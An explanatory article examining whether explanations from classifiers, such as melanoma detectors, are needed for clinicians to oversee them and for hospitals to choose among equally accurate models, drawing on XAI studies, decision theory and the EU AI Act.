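# Whether explanations are needed for human-machine teaming and for choosing among equally accurate models

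## What do the two claims say, and what counts as an explanation?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each case to one of a set of categories. A dermatology classifier, for example, takes a magnified photograph of a pigmented spot on the skin and labels the spot as either melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, or a naevus, an ordinary mole. The doctor sees the label, looks at the spot and decides whether to cut it out. Such products are already on the market, and *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of one in Australian primary care clinics. Most of these classifiers are deep neural networks with millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters why a photograph led to a particular label. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries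 to supply those reasons.

Researchers in this field often make two claims for their work. The first is that a doctor who doesn't know why a classifier answered "melanoma" cannot reliably tell when to follow it and when to overrule it. The second is that a hospital choosing between two classifiers with the same measured accuracy needs explanations to find out which to install. LIME, the method that popularised both claims, was introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The paper connects the claims to two kinds of trust: trusting one prediction enough to act on it, and trusting a model enough to put it into use. In its example of the first kind, a doctor receives the prediction "flu" with a short list of symptoms that count for it (sneezing, headache) and against it (no fatigue), and can check the list against her medical knowledge. For the second kind, the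 paper cites a dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. A model that uses the number has high measured accuracy, but a list of reasons that included "patient ID" would reveal the flaw.

The first claim also has a history in research on human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems share a task. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US Department of Defense's research agency, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) drew from this research the rule that machines must be observable and understandable to act as team players.

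Both claims come in three strengths, which call for different evidence.

| Explanations are... | Overseeing a classifier | Choosing between equally accurate models |
|---|---|---|
| necessary | Without them, the doctor cannot reliably separate good advice from bad | Without them, the hospital has no sound way to prefer one model |
| sufficient | With them, the doctor can do so | With them, the hospital finds the better model |
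| helpful | With them, the doctor decides better on average than with the bare answer | With them, the hospital picks the better model more often |

One well-documented setting in which doctors catch a classifier's mistakes from its answers alone would refute the general claim that explanations are necessary. The claim that explanations are sufficient fails if many doctors who have read them still follow bad advice. Whether explanations help is a question about averages, and the answer may well differ between tasks. Authors tend to blur these three claims. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that a doctor is "much better positioned" to decide with an intelligible explanation, which is a claim about help. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, called a solution that lets users interpret the system "crucial"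 for improving clinicians' diagnoses, which comes close to claiming necessity. They also built such a system and tested it with 116 clinicians, so their study can serve as the running example.

### What "equally accurate" means

Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the known answers in a set of examples, the training data. To estimate how it will do on new cases, they keep back other examples, the held-out test data, and measure its accuracy, the share of these it gets right. In a preprint of the same title, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) describe using 3,611 images of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and naevi from a public collection called HAM10000. They reserved 200 lesions for the test, half of them melanomas, and removed all other images of those lesions and all other lesions from the same patients. They used 2,646 of the remaining images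 for training and 599 for a validation set, which developers use for checks during development.

Plain accuracy misleads when one category is rare. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) used 5,403 naevi and 614 melanomas from the same collection, and noted that a model could reach 88% accuracy by always answering "naevus" (the counts give just under 90%). Because such a model would miss every melanoma, researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of naevi correctly identified. The model that always answers "naevus" scores 50% on this measure. Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen naevus.

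A fair score on held-out data applies only to similar data. Test images from the same collection share its cameras, clinics and habits, so a model may score well on them by relying on a spurious feature, an input pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but not where people will use the model. Rulers and surgical ink marks beside a lesion are known examples. The second claim starts from this gap between test scores and performance in use. Young and colleagues trained 30 networks on different samples of the data, with an average AUC of 85%, and compared individual networks with the same AUC. One correctly answered "melanoma" for a test image with a confidence of 0.999. Another wrongly answered "naevus" with a confidence of 0.996, and a heat map of what had influenced it highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. A hospital with only the two AUCs would have no reason to prefer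 either network. However, Young and colleagues also found that most of their heat maps did not unambiguously show anything of clinical meaning, so a few striking images should not be given too much weight.

### What the doctor would see

For both claims, an explanation is information about why a model gave an output, beyond the output itself and the model's confidence in it. A display of "melanoma, 93%" contains no explanation. The main kinds of explanation look quite different on a doctor's screen.

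Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. On a photograph it takes the form of a heat map, and the doctor sees, say, a red patch over the lower left of the lesion. Among 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer that *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* counted, 17 used explanations based on images, and the most common technique was Grad-CAM. It works on the last convolutional layer of the network, which consists of feature maps: coarse grids Aᵏ, each recording where in the image a certain learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score S for "melanoma" would change with each cell of a grid, averages this over the grid to obtain one weight αₖ per map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

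αₖ = average over cells (i, j) of ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The heat maps are coarse because the grids are coarse. In one case that Young and colleagues show, a naevus that all 30 networks misclassified as a melanoma, the heat map covered nearly the whole lesion, so a doctor could learn nothing from it. A sharper map would still show only which part of the image the network relied on, not what it detected there.

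Explanation by similar examples shows the doctor other lesions alongside the patient's. *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* describes a system that searches an archive for the closest matches and displays each with a red dot if its biopsy result was unfavourable or a green dot if it was normal. The doctor can then judge whether the lesions really are similar. Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, instead generated artificial lesions, some of which the classifier puts in the same class as the patient's and some in another.

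A counterfactual explanation shows how the input image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022, *GANterfactual*). The doctor might see her patient's lesion with a grey area faded out, and learn that the classifier would label this version "naevus". Most methods use a second network to generate the altered image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that the image may then reflect what the second network has learned a normal mole looks like, rather than the classifier's decision boundary. The most realistic image is therefore not always the most informative one for auditing the classifier.

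Some models, such as a checklist with points, are simple enough to read directly. The system of Chanda and colleagues comes close. Its neural network first estimates which of a list of established criteria a lesion shows, e.g. grey patterns, white lines, or black dots at the periphery. The system then classifies the lesion as melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma criteria. Any dermatologist can follow that rule and dispute it criterion by criterion. But only this last step is readable, because an ordinary neural network detects the criteria themselves. Chanda and colleagues used Grad-CAM to indicate where in the image it found them.

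A narrative explanation gives the reasons in ordinary prose and is the easiest kind to understand. Language models now usually write it: "The lesion is asymmetric and has an off-centre area without structure, both of which suggest melanoma." Chanda and colleagues also showed clinicians text, but that text listed the criteria from which the system had derived its answer. A language model given a photograph and a verdict can write an equally fluent paragraph whose reasons played no part in reaching that verdict.

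### Faithful or only plausible

The last contrast depends on a distinction that *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) made standard for language systems. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example of plausibility alone is a separate text generator trained on human explanations, which learns to sound like a person giving reasons, though nothing in its training guarantees that those are the reasons behind the model's answer. The paper argues that when legal consequences depend on an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that a plausible explanation convinces people of the model's answer whether or not that answer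 is correct.

In human-machine teaming, a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis gives the doctor one more reason to accept it. The hospital's choice between models depends even more on faithfulness, and an implausible explanation can be valuable there. The dark corners are no reason to diagnose a naevus, so a faithful map showing that the model relied on them counts against the model.

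Faithfulness and plausibility need not conflict. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them across several language models, using another language model to judge plausibility, but advised caution because the sample was small. Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. In the melanoma study, the system's most frequent reason for the answer "naevus" was the label "melanoma simulator", which one of the annotators had chosen for most of the naevi in the data. Many of the clinicians disagreed with this reason.

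How a doctor can tell whether an explanation is faithful depends on where it comes from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model, as with Grad-CAM, LIME or a narrative written afterwards. A readable model is its own explanation, so there is little doubt that the explanation is faithful. According to Chanda and colleagues, 27 of 29 studies in a 2022 review of explainable AI for dermoscopic images used post-hoc methods, which need no expert annotation and come ready-made in software libraries. Chanda and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who opposes post-hoc methods for high-stakes decisions because users must interpret the explanations themselves. If a heat map highlights the lower left of an image and the dermatologist finds a suspicious structure there, she will assume that the network reacted to that structure, though it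 may have reacted to an ink mark beside it.

Researchers can partly test whether post-hoc explanations are faithful. One test scrambles the network's parameters and computes the heat map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network has learned. Several popular methods have failed this test, producing little more than an outline of the object. Young and colleagues warn that this failure is easy to miss in dermatology, because doctors look for signs of melanoma at the border of a lesion. Grad-CAM passed their version of the test. Chanda and colleagues instead randomised the pixels that the heat map had marked as important and measured how much the classifier's score changed. Neither test shows that a doctor has interpreted the map correctly.

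Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour for inputs close to the case being explained. This may be enough for one patient, but it is not enough for choosing a model, since features that matter for one lesion may not matter for the next. They therefore proposed showing the user a selection of representative cases.

### How experiments test the first claim

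The standard experiment compares people deciding alone, with prediction-only support (the model's answer, with or without its confidence), and with both the prediction and an explanation. The outcome is usually team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with a model's advice.

Comparing unaided decisions with decisions made using only the model's prediction shows how much the prediction helps. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers must compare prediction-only support with the full display of prediction and explanation. Many favourable headlines could come from comparing the full display with no support, which combines the two effects and credits the explanation with the prediction's benefit. Researchers also need a fourth figure, the model's accuracy on its own, to see whether the team reaches complementary performance, meaning that it does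 better than either the person or the model alone.

In the melanoma study, clinicians working alone reached a balanced accuracy of 66.2%. With the classifier's answers they reached 72.3%, a statistically significant gain. Adding explanations brought them to 73.2%, which was not a significant further gain (P = 0.34). Nearly all of the improvement came before clinicians saw any explanations, which fits poorly with the claim that explanations are crucial to better diagnosis. Explanations did significantly raise clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, by about 12%, and their trust in the system, by about 18%, but neither rating measures whether the diagnosis is right.

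The same clinicians went through the three conditions in a fixed order and, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), diagnosed the same lesions each time, so practice could have contributed to any gain. Randomly assigning clinicians to separate groups would have avoided this. The last condition also showed them the classifier's confidence for each image for the first time, so the small final change mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the confidence. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, later found a significant gain from explanations, from 79.9% to 82.7% among 76 dermatologists. Their study had no condition without support, and participants again saw the images with explanations second.

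Team accuracy also doesn't distinguish between two opposite mistakes. Overreliance is accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. A doctor who always accepts the advice never underrelies, but she repeats every one of the model's errors, so her accuracy equals the model's. If the model is more accurate than a doctor, anything that makes her accept its advice more often will raise her accuracy, even if she gets no better at spotting its errors. The first claim is about spotting errors, so experiments have to report overreliance and underreliance separately. In the 2024 study, agreement with the classifier rose from 77.1% to 79.5% when explanations appeared, a small but significant change. On the images where the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. That increase was not significant, but the interval runs from a fall of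 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so a sizeable increase in overreliance is quite possible.

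## Why would someone overseeing a classifier need explanations?

The best-known case for explanations in human-machine teaming comes from the US military. DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA asked for models and explanation techniques that would let users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. On the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, it made the stronger claim that explainable AI "will be essential" if future soldiers are to manage their "machine partners".

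The programme was designed for two kinds of users. An intelligence analyst wants to know why a system flagged a particular activity in a mass of data, so that she can decide whether to investigate it. An operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission needs to know beforehand how it will behave, which requires general knowledge of what it does well and where it fails. A doctor using a skin classifier could use both kinds of knowledge, but she can get the general kind without explanations, for example from experience or from a table of the classifier's error rates for different types of lesion.

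Mueller and colleagues base the argument from teamwork on research into how people coordinate. Members of a team have to predict one another and maintain common ground, i.e. the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share. This research led to a list of ten rules for machines in a team. For instance, a machine should be predictable and directable, and it should signal its status and intentions to its teammates. Most of the rules concern behaviour, and a machine can follow many of them without giving reasons. If a classifier reliably shows low confidence on the images it handles badly, it signals its status well enough for a doctor to learn when to be careful. The comparison with human teams therefore supports the claim that people need to know when the classifier is likely to fail. It supports explaining single outputs only as far as explanations are a good way to find that out.

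DARPA's researchers ran user studies with about 12,700 participants, most of them unsupervised and online. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's manager, lists the findings. People preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. This last finding is the most relevant to oversight, but the slides give no effect sizes for it. They also describe a study in which radiologists saw examples chosen to explain a classifier for collapsed lungs. The radiologists could predict the classifier's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. Predicting the classifier's answer is useful, but a radiologist who wants to overrule it has to know when that answer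 is wrong.

### Goals that no metric captures

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) make a more general argument that starts from the limits of measurement. They first concede that many systems need no explanations, such as ad servers, postal code sorting, and aircraft collision avoidance. They say explanations are unnecessary if errors have no significant consequences, or if researchers have studied the problem so well and validated the system so thoroughly in real use that we trust its decisions despite occasional errors.

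They argue that explanations are needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. An incomplete problem statement leaves out something relevant, which produces a bias nobody has quantified. For example, a hospital wants a classifier that helps its patients, but the developers optimise accuracy on a set of labelled photographs, and their objective doesn't include the difference between accuracy and helping patients. More test data of the same kind would give a more precise measure of accuracy but wouldn't change that difference.

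*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), describes a 1990s project that built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One rule learned from the data was that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they had treated these patients aggressively, and the treatment worked well enough that fewer of them died. The rule correctly predicted what had happened in those hospitals, but using it to decide who could safely go home could have killed people. Held-out test data would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in it had received the same treatment. Anyone with medical training who read the rule could see that something was wrong.

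The example is a persuasive argument for explanations, but it doesn't show that every user needs them or that existing methods provide the right kind. The rule could be read directly, whereas a heat map or a list of influential features might have shown only that asthma mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, or why. A doctor might also have known enough to reject "low risk" for a patient with asthma without any explanation. The rule also showed that the error was systematic, which is more useful to the people deciding whether to install the model than to a doctor treating one patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that researchers had no agreed meaning for "interpretability", and that most techniques under investigation did not fit the pressing problems of machine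 learning in practice.

### How a reason can expose wrong advice

An explanation can help someone judge a single decision by giving them something to check. Suppose a classifier answers "melanoma" and gives as its reason an off-centre area without structure. If the doctor looks for this area and finds it, she has some grounds for accepting the answer. If it turns out to be a hair or a reflection, she has grounds for doubt. Without a reason, she can still compare the answer with her own diagnosis, but she has no specific feature to check.

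For this to work, the reason has to be faithful, and the doctor has to be able to judge it. Some researchers hold that an explanation helps only if the person can use it to verify the advice. Bad reasons also have to accompany wrong answers much more often than right ones, and how much more often depends on the model's accuracy.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and is right in 80 of 100 cases. The doctor finds its explanation unconvincing in 12 of the 20 cases where it is wrong and in 8 of the 80 where it is right. If she overrules it whenever she is unconvinced, she corrects 12 errors and overturns 8 correct answers, a net gain of 4. If she were unconvinced in only 6 of the 20 wrong cases, the same policy would correct 6 errors and overturn 8 correct answers, a net loss of 2. She would then do better to ignore her doubts, even though they would still be three times as frequent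 when the classifier is wrong as when it is right.

If p is the model's accuracy, overruling it on doubt alone improves accuracy only when the doctor is more than p/(1−p) times as likely to doubt a wrong answer as a right one. That factor is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%. The doctor's own reading of the lesion may also turn a weak doubt into a good reason to overrule. Still, the better the classifier, the more sharply its explanations have to separate its errors from its correct answers. They can't do this if doctors find nearly all of them sensible or nearly all of them strange.

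### What a rise in team accuracy can hide

Team accuracy depends on how people respond to good advice and to bad advice:

team accuracy = p·a + (1−p)·b

Here p is again the model's accuracy. Among cases where the model is right, a is the share in which the final decision is also right. Among cases where the model is wrong, b is the share in which the final decision is right. With two possible answers, 1−a is the rate of underreliance and 1−b is the rate of overreliance. If explanations let people spot wrong advice, they should raise b.

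In the following invented figures, one explanation merely makes people defer to the model more often, and another helps them to catch its errors.

| Support | a | b | Team accuracy if p = 0.8 | Team accuracy if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.95 | 0.30 | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| Explanation that raises deference | 0.98 | 0.15 | 81.4% | 89.7% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 0.95 | 0.50 | 86.0% | 90.5% |

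When the model is right 80% of the time, team accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82.0% with predictions alone and 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 81.4% with the explanation that raises deference. With the more accurate model, the same explanation raises team accuracy by 1.2 points, although people correct only half as many of the model's errors as they do without it. If the model's accuracy is p, the explanation gains 0.03p on correct advice and loses 0.15(1−p) on wrong advice, so it raises team accuracy only if p exceeds 0.15/0.18, or about 83%.

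With a very accurate model, a rise in the average can therefore come entirely from doctors following its advice more often. Patients still benefit, but a hospital could get the same benefit more cheaply by telling its doctors to trust the classifier more. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, the source of the small gain is unclear, since agreement with the classifier's wrong answers also rose slightly and neither change was statistically significant.

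The formula also shows when a team reaches complementary performance, i.e. beats both the person and the model. To beat the model, people have to correct more of its errors than they spoil of its right answers:

(1−p)·b > p·(1−a)

With p = 0.9, the explanation that raises deference fails this test. People correct the model in 1.5% of all cases and wrongly overrule it in 1.8%, so the team's accuracy is 89.7%, just below the model's 90%. The explanation that exposes errors passes, because people correct the model in 5% of all cases and wrongly overrule it in 4.5%. The team must also do better than the person alone, which is usually easier when the model is more accurate than the person.

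Complementary performance is a demanding but in some ways odd standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a poor doctor and a poor classifier can reach it by being slightly less bad together than either is alone. A team can reach it on average while doing worse for some group of patients, and the measure doesn't account for the doctor's time. It can be calculated only once the correct diagnoses are known, so it cannot guide a doctor looking at a new lesion. It does show whether keeping a person in the decision makes the decision more accurate. But for a hospital that keeps the doctor in any case, for legal or ethical reasons, the more relevant comparison is between the doctor with explanations and the doctor with only the prediction.

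### The objection from the ideal reasoner

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask what an explanation could be worth to a perfect decision-maker. In their example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease has a utility of 1, a biopsy that finds nothing has a utility of 0, and no biopsy has a utility ε somewhere in between. Before choosing, the physician observes a signal V, which may include the patient's features, the model's prediction and an explanation. A perfect physician knows how often each possible signal goes with disease. She works out the probability that this patient has it and takes the action with the higher expected utility, i.e. she performs the biopsy if the probability exceeds ε. Her average result is

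R(V) = average over signals v of max over actions a of E[u(a, s) | V = v],

where s is the true state of the patient and u(a, s) the utility of action a in that state. A further piece of information is worth something to her only if it raises R, which means that it has to change what she does for at least some patients.

Let X be the features of the case, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. The usual methods compute Z from X and Ŷ, and from this Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that

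R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a signal derived from another cannot be worth more than the original in any decision. Someone with the features and the prediction can derive the explanation from them, so adding it gives no new information about the patient. Someone with all three can ignore the explanation, so adding it cannot make the signals worth less either. The two sets of signals are therefore worth the same, whether the explanation is a heat map, a list of features or a set of similar cases, and however faithful it is.

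The proof shows that explanations can help only if people fail to extract all the information in the case or fail to act on it correctly. The same is true of predictions. Because a prediction is derived from the features, R(X, Ŷ) = R(X) whenever the physician has everything that went into the model. A perfect dermatologist who has the photograph would gain nothing from a classifier's reading of it, but real dermatologists do benefit from one, as the melanoma study found. The proof therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless in practice, just as it doesn't show that classifiers are.

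Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two such failures. A misinformed person perceives the features imprecisely. For example, she may overlook a structure in the lesion, and a heat map that highlights it saves her a complete search. A misoptimising person has the right beliefs but doesn't consistently choose the best action. The proof also assumes that the physician already knows how features, predictions and diseases are related. A doctor in her first week with a new classifier doesn't know this, and a few explanations could teach her, for example, that dark corners in photographs affect its predictions.

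Private knowledge, which supporters of explanations also often cite, becomes important in combination with human limits. The doctor can ask whether the mole itches or has grown, while the classifier has only the photograph. The proof still applies despite this difference, because X includes whatever the doctor knows, and a perfect reasoner would already combine it with the photograph in the best way. But a doctor who cannot work out what the classifier took into account may count the same evidence twice, or discard a good answer because she wrongly thinks it left something out. If she sees that the answer is based only on the colour of the lesion, she can more easily add what she knows of its history.

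Real overseers plausibly make incomplete use of a model's predictions and also have information the model lacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimated how much useful information various judgments contain. For detecting faked videos, a model's predictions contained about 65% of the information available for the decision, and people's own judgments about 15%. People who had seen the predictions reached only about 30%, so they left much of the model's information unused. The researchers also compared radiologists' written reports with the predictions of five models that read chest X-rays of the same patients, using blood tests as the standard. Each model's predictions contained information that the reports lacked, and vice versa.

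To test whether explanations help people use this information, Guo, Wu and colleagues asked 421 online participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a model's estimate. They gave two of each house's six features meaningless names and rescaled values, so that a model with access to those features would have information that people lacked. Some participants saw only the model's estimate. Others also saw SHAP values, a form of feature attribution that divides an estimate among the features, here in dollars. A third group saw the SHAP values with highlights on the features that gave the model information people tend to miss.

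The model's estimate alone reduced participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points. Ordinary SHAP values, which described what had influenced the model, added no measurable improvement, with a reduction of 5.88 points. With highlights designed around what people didn't already know, the reduction was 6.94 points, about one point more than with the estimate alone. But the researchers had built the missing knowledge into the task, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. To design the highlights, they had also collected people's unaided estimates beforehand, which a hospital would have to do for its own doctors.

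Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed two earlier experiments, and the results support the same account. In one, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without explanations. Heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty intervals overlap, so much of the gain may have had little to do with the model's actual reasons. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to what people had already learned from the text, and the effects ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of two. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that researchers could have predicted this disappointing result before running the study.

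### Is a good track record enough?

Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is misplaced. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors have long relied on treatments without knowing how they work, as they did with aspirin for decades. He argues that when causal knowledge is this patchy, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy empirically. Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people who call for interpretability usually want it as a means to other aims, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination, which they can often pursue in other ways. For instance, an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing a classifier's errors across groups.

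Whether the pneumonia example counts against London depends on what one validates. The model would have passed a test on held-out patients. A trial that let it decide who went home, and then counted deaths, would have revealed the flaw, but only through patients' deaths. Doctors use aspirin because of its demonstrated effects on patients, and a classifier with only a good test score has not met that standard. London's argument is therefore strongest for classifiers that have gone through trials in actual use. Even then, the trial validates only a particular combination of model, users and procedure. The value of b found among specialists may not hold for general practitioners, or for the same specialists after a year of getting used to the system.

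Some reasons for wanting explanations have little to do with accuracy, such as helping people contest decisions. Suppose a bank's credit classifier is right 95% of the time. A rejected applicant may be among the other 5%, and no validation study would help her show it. But if she learns that her low income counted against her, and the bank has recorded the wrong income, she can have it corrected. This explanation is for the applicant, though, and may not help the bank employee who oversees the classifier. A right to inspect her data and have someone decide her case afresh might also serve her as well as an explanation, or better.

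Explaining how a model works does not answer every complaint about it. Mueller and colleagues report four obstacles identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten: an algorithm may be confidential, too complex for a layperson, unreasonable even though its use of the data has a rational justification, or unjust. Techniques such as heat maps address the complexity, but an applicant who fully understands an unjust rule still wants to know how the bank justifies it under the law.

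The other reason to want explanations is accountability. If a surgeon removes a harmless mole on a classifier's advice, the patient may ask her to justify the decision. On London's view, she can at least answer that she used a procedure with a good record. Ferrario and colleagues develop this idea. They argue that whether patients, managers or regulators can reasonably accept what a doctor and a classifier have produced together depends on how reliable the joint process is. Evidence of reliability includes past complementary performance, the stability of the results when developers update the model, and the competence of the people involved. On this view, a decision can be justified even if nobody knows why the classifier gave its answer.

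This justifies relying on the procedure, and a patient may reasonably accept it. It is a weaker reason to blame the doctor when the procedure fails. A doctor who follows wrong advice she could not have recognised as wrong has done what the procedure required. If the hospital still holds her responsible, it owes her a way to recognise bad advice. Explanations could provide this, but so could reliable confidence scores or a second reader for doubtful cases.

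### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies heavily on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for each system must cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 mentions tools for interpretation, but neither article requires a separate explanation for every output. A provider could try to comply with good documentation,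 well-tested confidence scores and training.

Article 86 is closer to a right to an explanation. It applies to people affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deploying organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article thus helps people contest decisions rather than helping an overseer detect errors, and an organisation might comply without explaining the model's internal computation.

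A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Under the Act as passed in 2024, a skin classifier sold as a medical device would normally belong to the second group. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it would not give the patient a right to an explanation of a diagnosis made with such a device.

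Laws of this kind assume that people can provide the oversight they require. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies prescribe. Such policies can then do harm by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms and shifting responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose or built the system to front-line staff. An explanation on the screen could make this worse if it gives the impression that staff had everything they needed to catch an error.

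Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. For a classifier with explanations, that evidence would have to include measurements of b, with and without the explanations, from people like those who will oversee the classifier.

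## Do explanations improve decisions more than the bare prediction does?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in the experiments that had favoured explanations, people decided more accurately with explained advice than alone, but the model by itself would have done better. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a model and its explanations, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. When a model is that much more accurate than people are, they can improve just by following it more often.

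Bansal and colleagues, who included Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, therefore looked for tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked reviews so that the model got 84% right. In pilot tests, people working alone had judged 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly. On the law questions, the model scored 65% and people 67%. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

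The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one condition, with about 100 people in each. One group worked alone, another saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the simplest explanation used LIME to highlight the words that had counted most towards the model's answer. A second version also highlighted the words that counted for the opposite answer, and an "adaptive" version did this only when the model's confidence was below its median. To see whether better explanations would help more, one of the researchers also chose adaptive highlights by hand. For the law questions, the researchers found no automatic method that gave reasonable explanations, so they wrote short arguments for the answers by hand. In every condition, participants learned after each item whether they had been right.

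*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists the average scores of these groups. The table's last column covers only explanations of the model's chosen answer, and the figures for books and law questions are approximate.

| Task | Model alone | People alone | With answer and confidence | With explanation as well |
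|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Book reviews | 84% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 92% |
| Law school questions | 65% | 58% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

In all three tasks, people and model together did better than either alone (complementary performance), even without explanations. None of the differences between the last two columns was statistically significant. The adaptive highlights gave no significant improvement either, and the handwritten ones did no better than LIME's.

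The fourth column is evidence against the claim that explanations are necessary. On the beer reviews, the model was wrong in 16% of cases, and people who saw only its answers and confidence were 5 percentage points more accurate than it was. They must therefore have corrected at least 5/16 (31%) of its errors, and more if they also changed some of its right answers to wrong ones. They could oversee this model usefully without knowing its reasons. But almost anyone can tell whether a beer review is favourable, so the result might not hold for tasks that require rare expertise.

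### Right and wrong advice

The highlights for the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, the highlights made people less accurate on the beer reviews, and the written arguments made them less accurate on the law questions. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. People had become more willing to accept the model's advice but no better at telling which advice to accept.

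The book reviews were an exception, where the highlights raised accuracy by about 5% compared with showing confidence alone when the model's advice was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the model's mistakes on books were easy to see. Participants who noticed several mistakes may have learned to rely on the model less, and comments from participants in the book task reported ignoring it more often than comments in the other tasks did. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of product reviews, described above, used the same experiments. It estimated how much each type of explanation could add by itself to what people already knew, and found close to zero for every type except these highlights on the book reviews.

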